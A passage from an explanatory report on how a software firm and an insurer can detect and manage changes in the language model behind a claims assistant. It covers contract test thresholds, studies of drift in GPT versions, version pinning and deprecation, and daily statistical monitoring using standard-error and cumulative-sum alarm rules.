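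The FDA's approach is the most useful for a contract, because the companies agree on the tests before anyone sees the results. The insurer could authorise the software firm to adopt new model versions without further approval if they meet three conditions: a paired test on 1,000 questions rules out a drop of more than three points, no reply promises payment for an excluded loss, and nine in ten replies arrive within eight seconds. Any other change would need the insurer's consent. This would satisfy the purpose of CCC-05 without a meeting for every update.

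### Changes that nobody announces

None of these rules helps a company that doesn't know about a change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of this problem, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

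The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had confused behaviour with capability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. In their own tests, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", which suggested that neither was really checking. The number of working programs fell because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the study ran the output without removing them.

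When Chen and colleagues added composite numbers to the test, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less responsive to a prompt to reason step by step. A different prompt might have restored the old performance, so the result is poor evidence that the model had lost capability. But an application that sent the old prompt would have received worse answers, and one that ran the generated code directly would have failed, so changed behaviour is reason enough for the software firm to test again.

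Newer methods focus on detecting that a service has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token from a service and records the probabilities returned with it. Averaging these probabilities removes most of the random variation, and a statistical test compares the averages from different days. The method detected changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only if the service returns token probabilities.

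Otherwise, the firm can use the monitor by Leshin and colleagues, which needs only the answers. Neither method can show whether the answers have become worse or detect a change in the insurer's documents that bypasses the assistant. The software firm should therefore use the methods to decide when to run its own questions about cover, and base any rollback on the answers to those questions.

### Version pinning and its limits

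The simplest defence is version pinning, in which the software firm's application requests one named version of the model instead of the newest one. Policyholders then get a new version only after the firm has tested it and changed the name in its settings. Pinning also makes faults easier to trace, because the firm can usually rule out a new model as the cause.

However, the configuration behind a pinned model name can change. Ristea and Mavroudis found this at OpenAI even for dated names, so an application that uses a pinned name still needs monitoring.

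Model providers also withdraw old versions. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The firm's staged release takes four weeks, which leaves about a month to test the successor, rewrite prompts and let the insurer do its own check. If the first candidate fails, the firm may run out of time. It should start testing a successor when one becomes available, and should not promise in its contract with the insurer to keep a version for longer than the supplier does. A firm that runs an open-weight model itself can keep the weights indefinitely, but still has to update the serving software to fix security faults.

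Finally, pinning delays improvements. For example, an application that stayed on GPT-5.6 Sol after the release of GPT-6 Astra would have kept the older model's higher risk of unintended outcomes. A firm that skips several versions also takes on all their changes at once, so it has more possible causes to investigate when a test fails. A reasonable compromise is to pin the version but run the baseline on each new release, even if the firm doesn't plan to adopt it.

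### A daily check of the claims assistant

Suppose the software firm sends the released assistant the same 200 prompts every day, and it normally passes 90% of them. The standard error of one day's score is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

A common rule raises an alarm when a score falls by more than three standard errors, here about 6.4 points. That means the assistant passes 167 prompts or fewer, instead of the usual 180. If nothing has changed, this happens by chance about once a year. But if the true pass rate drops by two points and stays there, the daily chance of an alarm is 3.7%, so the firm would wait an average of 27 days for one. With 10,000 conversations a month, the assistant would give about 180 extra wrong answers in that time.

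The standard error of 2.1 points was calculated as if every prompt had the same 90% chance of passing. In practice, the assistant passes some prompts every day and varies on others, so the total varies less than the formula predicts. If it always passed 160 prompts and passed the other 40 half the time, the average would still be 90%, but the standard error would be 1.6 points and a fall of only 4.7 points would trigger the alarm. The firm should measure the variation over the first few weeks instead of relying on the formula.

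A cumulative sum finds small, lasting drops sooner because it adds up evidence from many days. Each day, the firm takes the shortfall from 90%, subtracts an allowance and adds the result to a running total, which can't go below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + shortfall − allowance)

The allowance is usually half the drop that the firm wants to detect, so it is one point for a two-point drop. If the scores on three days are 87%, 89.5% and 86%, the shortfalls from 90% are 3, 0.5 and 4 points. After the allowance is subtracted from each shortfall, the running total goes from zero to 2, then 1.5, then 4.5. The total falls back towards zero on an ordinary good day, but rises by about one point a day after a lasting two-point drop.

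If the firm raises the alarm when the total exceeds 10 points, false alarms are more than a year apart on average. The approximate waiting times, assuming that each prompt has the same chance of passing and the days are independent, are:

| Lasting drop in the pass rate | Three-standard-error rule | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 84 days | 34 days |
| 2 points | 27 days | 10 days |
| 3 points | 11 days | 6 days |
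| 10 points | 1.1 days | 1.7 days |

The single-day rule detects a large drop slightly sooner, so the firm should run both rules. It should also keep a separate total for questions about exclusions, because a serious decline there might barely change the overall score.

The test itself may cause a false alarm. If another company's model grades the answers, an update to that model can lower the score even though the assistant hasn't changed. The firm can detect this by having the grader mark the same set of old answers every week, because the marks should hardly change. A false alarm can also occur if the insurer revises a policy and nobody updates the test's expected answers.

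Once the firm has ruled out these causes, it can run the full baseline of 1,000 questions and compare the results, question by question, with those of the approved version. The running total also helps to find the cause, because the last day it stood at zero is roughly when the decline began. The firm can check its own change log for changes around that date and ask the platform's operator what changed then.
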